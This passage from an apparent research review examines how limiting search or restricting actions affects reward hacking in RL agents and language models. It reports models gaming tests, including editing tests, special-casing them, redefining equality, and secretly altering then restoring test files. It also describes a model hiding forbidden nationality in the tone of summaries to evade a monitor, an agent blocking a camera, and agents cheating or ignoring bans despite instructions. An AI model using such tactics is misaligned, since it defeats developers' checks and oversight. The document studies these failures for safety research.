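| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy objective | True objective | What the maximizer did |
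|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Keep the car far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Lean forward at the ankle | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score points | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

Quantilizers achieved a higher true score than the maximizer in all three environments, but they did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger values of q did not. Carey describes the results more favorably in the abstract, reporting that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks.

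The results match the theory only loosely. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, because its hidden value could never be positive, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. One likely reason is that people who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to perform better, so the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores were good ones to copy.

Another problem is that a low q leaves little data to learn from. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only a sample from the base distribution and learned an approximate copy of the selected behavior. At q = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A neural network trained on four games may imitate them badly, even if they are excellent. Lowering q can therefore reduce performance before the agent finds any flaw in the proxy.

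Imitation is the simplest safe choice in these tests, so a quantilizer that does no better than the people it copies adds some extra risk for no benefit. Carey's experiments show that a milder search can avoid gross reward hacking, but they include only one clear case where it also improved on its base distribution.

### Finer control, longer training and larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) increased the capability of agents that maximized a faulty proxy. They wrote nine proxies for the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. They defined optimization power as the effective search space of policies available to an agent, which depends on its network size, training time, actions and observations.

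This definition combines the size of the plan space with the amount of search. Finer actions enlarge the plan space, and longer training increases the search. A larger network can do both, because it can represent more policies and may learn better ones.

| What the researchers increased | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
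| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Amount of infection testing | Pandemic | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |
| Network size | All four | Usually rose | Fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly for four of them |

To vary the precision of actions, the researchers rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. With smaller steps, the agent earned less true reward but about the same proxy reward, so developers watching only the proxy would have seen no sign of the decline. Coarser control would have protected the true objective with almost no loss of proxy reward.

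In Riverraid, the true objective was to survive while flying smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Early training improved both scores, but then the true reward fell as the proxy kept rising. Stopping early would have helped, but only if the developers could tell when the two scores had begun to diverge. The tests of precision and training time used different environments, so they don't show whether limiting precision or limiting training time is more effective.

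Pan and colleagues report sudden changes only when they varied network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, with average speed as its proxy for average journey time. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, networks stopped the cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

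Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of this. The result resembles the sudden failure that Demski and Garrabrant feared from lowering q, although here the researchers changed the network's size rather than how hard it searched. But more capability was not always harmful. When the researchers rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger networks usually flew better and earned more points in the ordinary game. Some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

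Checking whether the proxy and true reward usually rise together would not have caught most of these problems. In most cases the two were strongly and positively correlated, even for agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. Of the four cases the researchers examined most closely, only the one with the blocked ramp had a negative correlation.

They also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. One measure ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic task but only 45% of the time in the pandemic task, slightly worse than guessing. Another did so 88% of the time in the pandemic task but 57% in one traffic task. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task.

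### Penalizing actions or the states they lead to

The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* suggest why comparing actions can fail. They reuse the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and add a language-model task and a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. In each, an agent maximizes a proxy minus a penalty for departing from a base policy.

The researchers compared ways of measuring that departure. An action penalty is based on how the agent's choices differ from the base policy's in the situations the agent reaches. A state penalty is based on how often the agent reaches each situation, and a combined penalty is based on how often it takes each action in each situation.

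In the insulin simulation, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so an agent can raise its score by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An action penalty therefore stays small even as a state penalty rises with the unusual glucose levels. Small departures can also add up in this way when a system quantilizes each decision separately.

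The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
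| Penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

All the penalties prevented the huge losses that came from maximizing the proxy alone. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, however, the action penalty left the agent no better than the base policy. The combined penalty beat both the base policy and the action penalty in all four tasks. In the insulin task, it achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

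The state penalty alone was less reliable. It beat the action penalty in three tasks but did much worse in traffic, where it barely improved on the base policy. In that task, it evidently matters both how often a car gets into a given position and what it does there.

These figures use χ² divergence, which penalizes rare behavior more heavily than KL divergence. If an agent does something 100 times as often as the base policy, the χ² penalty weights that behavior by about 100, while KL weights it by the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. With KL, the combined penalty also beat the action penalty in all four tasks. But with a KL penalty on states alone, the traffic results varied so much that at least one of the five runs must have gone very badly.

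A penalty on states is harder to apply because nobody can calculate it directly in large environments. The researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the base policy's and used that network's output to estimate the penalty. They also used the true reward, which real designers may be unable to measure, to choose the best penalty strength. But state and combined penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths than action penalties, so a poor guess at the strength should matter less.

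These penalties can discourage exploits that nobody has listed. People hardly ever stop indefinitely on a highway ramp, so an agent that blocks the ramp is behaving very differently from a base policy modeled on human drivers. The penalties can also limit improvement, most clearly in the pandemic task, where training with the best one, a KL penalty on states, achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. Much of the remaining improvement probably required policies unlike the base policy.

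## Experiments with language models

Researchers can vary how hard a language model searches by sampling more answers or training it for longer. They can also restrict a model that writes code, for example by removing its access to a file.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of answers changes as the search intensifies. Developers often train reward models to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Asking people to compare answers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels to imitate it. The experiments used the imitators' scores as the proxy and the original model's scores as the true reward.

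Gao and colleagues optimized a language model against the proxy with best-of-n and, separately, with reinforcement learning. Under both methods, the true reward rose and later fell. It fit the curve d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means the proxy's errors overtake the gain sooner.

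For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, the formula that Wahi cites as a bound. If all possible answers are ranked by score, an answer at percentile u (as a fraction) becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under best-of-n. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over best-of-n answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

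The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence (natural logarithms) | True reward, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

In this example, a developer who stops at 10 draws gives up a sixth of the possible gain. One who goes from 147 draws to 60,000 loses a third of it and generates 400 times as many answers. Limiting the search therefore reduces the gain before the peak and prevents losses after it. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the real curve from data on up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

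Larger reward models and those trained on more data led to a higher peak in true reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This differs from the sudden failures that Pan and colleagues saw in larger networks.

A stronger KL penalty made reinforcement learning stop closer to the original model, but did not raise the true reward at any given distance from it. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to stopping training early, and caution that it may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for a similar amount of optimization, so the same KL limit may be strict for one method and loose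 for the other.

Similar curves appear when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. The paper also tested a correction for answer length, which models can exploit to win approval. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and divergence, but overoptimization remained and may have become worse, evidently because the models could still exploit other flaws.

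### Choosing where to stop

If true reward has a peak, developers could try to find it and stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, a procedure for doing this using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. HedgeTune can set the number of draws or adjust soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers better odds. This lets a developer draw many answers without always taking the top one.

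In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the highest-scoring ones. Even when just the top 5% had misleading scores, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards. They also trained small reward models on preference data, some of it with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. With some of these proxies, true reward had a peak that tuning could find. Others conflicted with the true reward throughout, so the best policy was to ignore their scores.

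HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward either moves in one direction as the search intensifies or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is in the bottom half, 0 from there to the 99.99th percentile, 1 again up to the 99.99999th percentile, and 0 above that. The average true reward from best-of-n is then 0.5 with one draw, 0.01 with 100, 0.99 with 100,000 and almost 0 with a billion. The theorem needs a further condition that rules out such patterns.

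As with lowering q, good results at up to 100,000 draws would give no warning of the collapse. HedgeTune can only allow for errors that appear in its sample, so it is little help against an exploit that turns up once in ten million answers.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that uses a χ² penalty, like the one in *Correlated Proxies*, to limit optimization pressure however many answers it draws. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as it drew more answers. The new method's accuracy did not fall, and its proxy score stopped rising at a level set by the strength of the penalty.

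Huang and colleagues also prove that any method of choosing among a model's answers can do badly when good answers are rare. Suppose the model gives the best answer once in 1,000 tries on average, and the reward model's typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method, there is then a case where the chosen answer is at least 0.08 worse than the best one. If the best answer is ten times rarer, the gap can be at least 0.25. These are worst cases, but they suggest that developers will find it hardest to keep the unusual good plans that make a strong search attractive.

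*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes another pessimistic method, which kept improving on GSM8K as more answers were sampled, while ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse. The paper warns that a method that is too conservative can reject better answers because they are slightly unusual. Both sets of results concern problems with a definite answer that the base model often finds, so they do not test whether such methods lose good plans that the model rarely produces.

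### More training and more reasoning

Longer training does not always lead to more reward hacking, even though it gives a model more chances to discover an exploit. In an experiment reported in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), training models on easy coding problems for 800 steps instead of 400 left hacking and performance nearly the same. Easy problems had already led to less hacking than hard ones, perhaps because a model that can earn its reward honestly gains less from an exploit.

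Evidence on reasoning is less direct. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compares models that wrote out their reasoning with the same models answering immediately. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on data that included some reward hacking, and they used a monitor to measure internal activity associated with it. When 5% or 10% of the data involved hacking, written reasoning increased this activity in Llama and Falcon models, but the effect was weaker or reversed in Qwen models. An increase in this activity may not lead to more hacking.

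### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method from Google DeepMind that restricts a model's planning by reinforcing each action only for its immediate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning also reinforces an action for rewards from much later steps. The method aims to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, even when nobody can recognize the hacking. To encourage useful preparation, the immediate reward can include an overseer's prediction of how much the action will help later.

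In the main example, a model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code. Another model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. The code's score depends on how many of those tests it passes.

Suppose the problem is to decide whether a number is prime. The model could write ten tests that all use prime numbers. Each test is correct, but code that always answers "yes" will pass them all. If the tests and the code are each scored out of 1, this plan scores 2. A varied set of tests also scores 1, but a real attempt at the code might pass only 70% of them, for a total of 1.7.

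Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the total scores for the tests and the code, so it favors easy tests. With MONA, writing the tests earns 1 point whether or not they are easy, and the later score for the code doesn't reward the model for making them easy. MONA restricts what training rewards but doesn't forbid plans, so the model can still write easy tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash in this way ten times with each method, using the same scores for both. During training, both kinds of model tried writing easy tests, but only the ordinary models learned to use this exploit. They earned more training reward than the MONA models but did worse on separate, high-quality tests, so the restriction improved the code in this case.

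Another experiment tested an exploit that was harder to see. A model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

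The ordinary models learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the summary was more negative for the English applicant than for the Welsh one. The monitor rarely flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary models' scores fell sharply but the MONA models' scores did not. The MONA models scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information. To block the ordinary models' signal with a blacklist, its designers would have had to think of tone in advance.

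This protection depends on where the overseer's prediction comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced that prediction with the actual result of a fixed copy of the model finishing the task, the exploit returned. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed copy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out.

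In a simple gridworld, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected this. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With a horizon of one step, it did not do this, provided the overseer's predictions were good. When the researchers made the predictions less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even then, some horizons were long enough for the agent to perform well but short enough to prevent the exploit.

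MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming example, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also limits capability, because a model rewarded for steps that look sensible is unlikely to learn a brilliant strategy that people do not understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could produce anything like "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players until it proved decisive. They do not recommend the method for current systems but present it as preparation for more capable ones.

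### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compare several ways to discourage coding agents from cheating. They changed the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2 while a test expects 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions, so any that passed the tests must have cheated.

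Cheating was common on tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real software projects with many files. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks with one altered test result and 54% of those with directly contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one altered test result.

The agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognized a particular test, counted how often a function had run so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or changed the meaning of "equal". GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

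Zhong and colleagues then changed what the agents could see and do. The last row of the table concerns LiveCodeBench and the others SWE-bench.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Fell to near zero | Performance fell |
| Make the tests read-only | Fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Performance recovered from the loss caused by hiding the tests |
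| Let the agent stop and ask for human help | Fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1 | Performance fell slightly |
| Allow one submission instead of several | Fell from 38% to 33% on average | Pass rate fell from 83% to 80% |
| Give the strictest instructions instead of looser ones | Fell from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 | No significant difference |

Hiding the tests works because an agent cannot easily aim at a wrong answer it has never seen. But honest programmers also learn from tests, so hiding them removes useful information along with the opportunity to cheat. Read-only access is a narrower restriction that keeps this information, but it blocks only one of the four methods of cheating, editing the tests. Agents can still use the other three without changing the test file. For an agent that would otherwise edit the tests, those three are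 close to the nearest unblocked strategy.

Letting an agent ask for help adds a plan instead of removing one. Without that option, an agent given an impossible task has to either fail or cheat. Whitelists should therefore probably include a harmless way to give up, although the result for Claude Opus 4.1 shows that an agent may not use it.

Limiting the number of submissions was the closest thing in this experiment to a milder search. It removed about an eighth of the cheating and lowered honest performance by 3 percentage points. One reason it did not help more may be that agents often cheat before they have failed repeatedly. *Truthgate* (2026) analyzed 55 cases of cheating on similar impossible tasks. In 16 of them, the agent wrote code to recognize the test in its first attempt, before running anything. The median cheat came at the fourth turn, and the number of failed tests beforehand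 did not predict which agents would cheat. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a limit on attempts would come too late to prevent many cases of cheating.

*Truthgate* also describes three runs in which a Claude Sonnet model changed the test file, ran the tests, and restored the original file in its next action. Someone who inspected only the final files would have found nothing wrong. Read-only access to the test file would have blocked that method, whether or not anyone had thought of it.

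ImpossibleBench shows how agents respond when a task cannot be completed honestly, but not how often they cheat on ordinary work, where many of them could succeed honestly.

### Closing loopholes and asking for honesty

A combination of restrictions can work better than any one of them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested language-model agents with access to tools, before and after the researchers made the environment harder to exploit. The combined measures reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, a drop of 87.7%, with no detectable change in the share of tasks that agents completed. Protecting the evaluation system was the most effective single measure and cut exploits by 41.5%, while limiting access to files cut them by 36.9%.

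This is the best evidence here that a restriction can leave good plans available, since the agents didn't need the access that the researchers removed. But the researchers could count only exploits that they knew how to recognize, and the remaining 0.8% shows that they had not blocked every route even to those.

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers deliberately let a model rewrite the tests used to score it so they could study reward hacking and try to correct the model's internal representations. They acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their method.

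A written prohibition takes even less effort, but it leaves the forbidden plan available. *CheatBench* (2026) measured cheating by recent agents and found overall rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Telling agents "Don't cheat!" or asking for their own work often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not read a colleague's designs and then immediately opened them.

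*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. A developer who relies on instructions therefore needs to know how the particular model responds to them, while a file permission works the same way for every model. The paper also reports that in games where agents kept a memory between rounds, those that started hacking tended to continue.

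### Longer tasks and stronger models

Limiting task length plausibly improves safety, because longer tasks offer more combinations of steps to exploit. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploits were rare when a task required one or two linked steps, rose moderately up to four, and rose sharply at five. *SpecBench* (2026) found a similar trend in larger programming projects. Its measure of reward hacking reached at most 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, project size explained only about a fifth of the variation in severity. A developer who splits a large project into small tasks may also lose the benefits of having one agent plan the whole project.

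Findings conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) gave 13 coding agents a visible score to improve over repeated rounds and recorded exploitation in 403 of 1,326 runs. Agents that performed better on a private test also exploited the visible score more often, with a correlation of 0.72. But *SpecBench* found that less capable models tended to hack more.

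These results may differ because capability helps a model both to cheat and to succeed honestly. On an impossible task, only cheating can succeed, so extra capability can only help the model cheat. On a large but possible project, a more capable model is more likely to be able to do the work. The effect of task difficulty fits this explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found more hacking on harder tasks, where honest success is less likely. Zhong and colleagues found less cheating on the impossible versions of harder tasks, where an agent must understand more of the software even to cheat. Developers therefore cannot assume that making an agent more capable will make it safer or more dangerous.

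### Both limits on the same model

No published experiment appears to have varied the strength of a restriction and the strength of a search together on the same language model and tasks. Such an experiment is needed to determine which limit reduces capability less for the same reduction in harm. Zhong and colleagues separately varied test access and the number of submissions on the same models and tasks. Hiding the tests prevented far more cheating than allowing only one submission, but both reduced honest performance.

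Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) come closer to testing restriction and limited search together in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to reject some of a model's answers, then applied best-of-n to the rest. For each of 714 prompts from collections used to test whether models produce harmful content, they drew up to 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model. A different classifier judged whether the chosen answer was safe.

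With one draw, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 draws, the share of unsafe answers among those chosen rose to 13.4%. The filter was equally strict in both cases, but its mistakes did more harm when the search was harder. The proxy score also rose, while another model's assessment of the answers, which included safety, got worse.

Drawing more answers could have led the system to choose unsafe ones more often, either by exposing it to more of them or by helping them outscore safe answers. Wachi and colleagues separated the two effects. As the number of draws rose, it became less common for only unsafe answers to pass the filter. The increase in unsafe choices came from more cases where an unsafe answer beat an available safe one.

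The choice of proxy changed the result. When Wachi and colleagues switched to a different reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers and filter, the share of unsafe choices fell from 9.1% to 6.8% as the number of draws rose to 256. Searching more made the system safer because Skywork usually ranked safe answers above the unsafe ones that had passed the filter. A χ² penalty, which had reduced the problem with the original proxy, gave 8.7% with Skywork, worse than unrestrained best-of-n.

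A more accurate filter may not solve the problem either. Wachi and colleagues prove that even if unsafe answers hardly ever pass, best-of-n will almost certainly choose one after enough draws if those answers reach the highest scores sufficiently more often than safe answers do. They also prove that limiting how far selection moves from the filtered answers bounds the risk, however many draws the system makes. Like the quantilizer's bound, this one depends on the starting risk, which here is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter.

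The main results use one filter threshold, so they do not show how much harder a developer could safely search with a stricter filter. A fuller experiment would test several thresholds at each number of draws and record both the harmful choices and the quality of the rest. It would also test agents, which can use the result of one attempt to plan the next. Wachi and colleagues assume that the system draws each answer independently. They suspect that an agent's search could exploit a filter's mistakes more strongly, but have not measured this.

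## Measurements of what each limit costs in capability

A precaution that makes an AI much less useful may be a worse choice than one that protects less. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's researchers accept that confining an AI to well-scoped tasks makes it less useful, because a person must keep issuing instructions, but they judge the loss to be small. They expect a much larger loss from satisficers and quantilizers, which weaken planning and execution on every task, and they do not expect the benefits to justify it.

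Both are judgements rather than measurements. According to the paper, most methods of limiting optimization have not been tested in frontier systems, the most capable models of their day. The exception is short-horizon training with an overseer's approval, as in MONA. The paper recommends measuring the trade-off between safety and performance in conditions as close as possible to real use.

A milder search can reduce success on hard tasks much more than on easy ones. Suppose a model writes a correct fix for a software bug in a share p of its attempts, and a scorer ranks every correct fix above every wrong one. A q-quantilizer then succeeds with probability p/q, or every time if p is at least q. With q = 0.1, it always fixes bugs that the model fixes half the time. It fixes half of those that the model fixes 5% of the time, and only 1% of those that the model fixes once in 1,000 attempts.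 A long enough search for the highest score would fix them all. To succeed more often on hard tasks, developers could use a smaller q where mistakes do little harm.

### Drexler's bounded services

The Google DeepMind paper cites the engineer K. Eric Drexler for its view of restriction. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes building many AI services that each perform a bounded task, instead of one general agent that pursues goals in the world. Drexler claims that together the services could eventually do everything a general agent could, including developing new services, so general agents would "offer no compelling value".

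Drexler would restrict a system's task but not its knowledge. His example of a safe service is language translation. A translation system can benefit from extensive knowledge of the world and might one day surpass every human translator while still only translating.

Drexler would not make an AI search mildly. He argues that strong optimization can itself constrain a system. For example, developers who press a translation system for quality, speed and low cost leave it little capacity for anything unrelated to translation. Yudkowsky would combine a small task with mild optimization, whereas Drexler expects a bounded task to make strong optimization much safer.

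What a strong search finds depends on its objective. If developers train an AI translator on customers' ratings, the search might find flattering translations that customers rate higher than accurate ones. Drexler grants that competition may favor systems whose messages are perversely appealing, and that bounded services reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI without solving it.

His claim about capability is easier to test. He argues that even high-level engineering design breaks down into distinct subtasks, none of which needs an agent. If he is right, a model that follows steps set by people should do about as well as the same model choosing its own steps.

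### Fixed workflows and free agents

Software repair offers a rough test of how each limit affects capability. SWE-bench gives a system a problem report and the code from a real Python project, then tests the system's fix. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) classifies the competing systems by who controls the work. At one extreme, people write the whole sequence of steps in advance. In the middle, they define stages and the allowed moves between them. At the other extreme, the model decides everything.

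*SWE-agent* (2024) introduced a system of the free kind, in which the model chooses each command after seeing the result of the last. Later that year, Xia, Deng and colleagues tried a fixed sequence in *Agentless* (2024), where the model never decides what to do next. Their program prompts a model to identify suspicious files, then functions, then lines. The model then writes several candidate fixes, and the program picks one by running tests and taking a majority vote.

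With OpenAI's GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent solved 18.3% with the same model at $2.53 per problem. This comparison favors restriction, although MentatBot, a commercial agent whose code is not public, reached 38.0% with GPT-4o.

The comparison also mixes the two kinds of limit. Agentless wrote 40 candidate fixes for each problem, while SWE-agent submitted the result of a single attempt. Agentless gave the model fewer kinds of step but searched more widely among possible fixes, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra search.

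*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) removes most of this difference. It tested four models on 300 recent problems, using Agentless with only one candidate fix, SWE-agent, and OpenHands, another free agent. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Agentless (fixed steps) | SWE-agent (free) | OpenHands (free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 16.3 | 11.3 |
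| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.3 | 17.7 | 17.7 |

GPT-4o still did best with fixed steps, but it solved only five more problems out of 300 that way than with SWE-agent, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 53 problems with each free agent and 34 with fixed steps. The fixed workflow produced nearly the same score with every model, so a developer using it would have gained nothing by switching from GPT-4o to Claude.

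Some of Claude's loss under Agentless had little to do with its reduced freedom. There, 32% of its fixes were in a form that could not be applied to the code, compared with about 16% in the free agents. If its fixes had applied as often as in the free agents, and the additional ones had succeeded at the same rate as the rest, it would have solved about 14%, closing roughly two-fifths of the gap.

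These results fit a prediction in *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of small coding models. According to the report, free agents will overtake fixed workflows as models improve, because the models will learn to control the order of the work themselves. If that is right, a stronger model loses more capability when it is held to a fixed workflow. Measurements on a weak model would then understate the loss for a strong one, and Drexler's claim would become harder to defend for tasks of this kind.

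Developers may also use restriction only as a stage of training. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) trained a model on the separate steps of a fixed workflow, then trained it as an agent free to choose its own steps. The first stage made the second more stable and efficient. The resulting agent regains the benefits of freedom but loses whatever protection the fixed workflow provided.

### Narrower choices that improved results

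A restriction need not reduce capability if it removes only bad choices. The SWE-agent paper tested GPT-4 Turbo with an ordinary command line, which is in principle enough to search, edit and test any file, and with SWE-agent's specially designed commands. The model solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite with the command line and 18.0% with the designed commands. The paper also tested the effect of changing one feature at a time.

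| Version of SWE-agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 18.0% |
| Accepts edits that introduce major errors | 15.0% |
| Shows whole files instead of 100 lines at a time | 12.7% |
| Shows 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| Keeps the full record of earlier results | 15.0% |
| Has no special search command | 15.7% |
| Has a search command that shows results one by one | 12.0% |
| Has no special editing command | 10.3% |

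The standard version rejects an edit with a major error, such as a missing parenthesis, and prompts the model to try again. This mattered because GPT-4 Turbo often got stuck. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit. Blocking the rejected edits removes no good plan, because nobody wants them.

The search commands show that an extra option can do harm. When the model had a command that displayed matches one at a time, it tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or memory. It did better with no special search command. A more capable model might have ignored the harmful command. Three percentage points on this benchmark are only nine problems, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

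More recent models seem to depend less on such details. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on repairing crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, using three agents with different sets of tools, and the three performed similarly overall. But an agent with few tools can still have a large plan space. Even with only a command line, it can write its own search program, so this experiment shows little about how much capability a real restriction would remove.

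*XFlow* (2026) tested a system that puts an agent's working rules into an executable protocol. An agent with only written instructions to run the relevant tests may stop doing so after many steps. Adding the protocol to a simple agent with the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, from 77.4% to 79.8%. The gain of 12 problems is small, but the scores show no sign that the protocol reduced capability.

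### Forbidding an agent to run code

In a stricter experiment, *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept each agent and model the same and changed only whether the agent could run tests and project scripts, which programmers do all the time. In public records of 7,745 earlier repair attempts, agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per problem, so a ban might be expected to seriously reduce performance.

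The experiments used three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Under the ban, the instructions told the agent not to run tests, and the software the project needed was missing. Other versions limited the agent to one or three test runs, or reminded it that every run had a cost. The table averages the results from two sets of 100 problems.

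| Permission to run code | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 73.5% | 10.0% |
| Budget of one test run | 62.5% | 70.0% | 15.5% |
| Budget of three test runs | 63.5% | 71.0% | 9.0% |
| Unlimited, with a reminder of the cost | 65.0% | 71.0% | 11.0% |
| Unlimited | 65.5% | 74.0% | 10.0% |

For the two commercial agents, the ban lowered the score by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes disobeyed the ban, so Lin and colleagues repeated one set of problems with the commands for running code blocked. It could still edit files and use read-only commands, and it solved 63 problems instead of 67.

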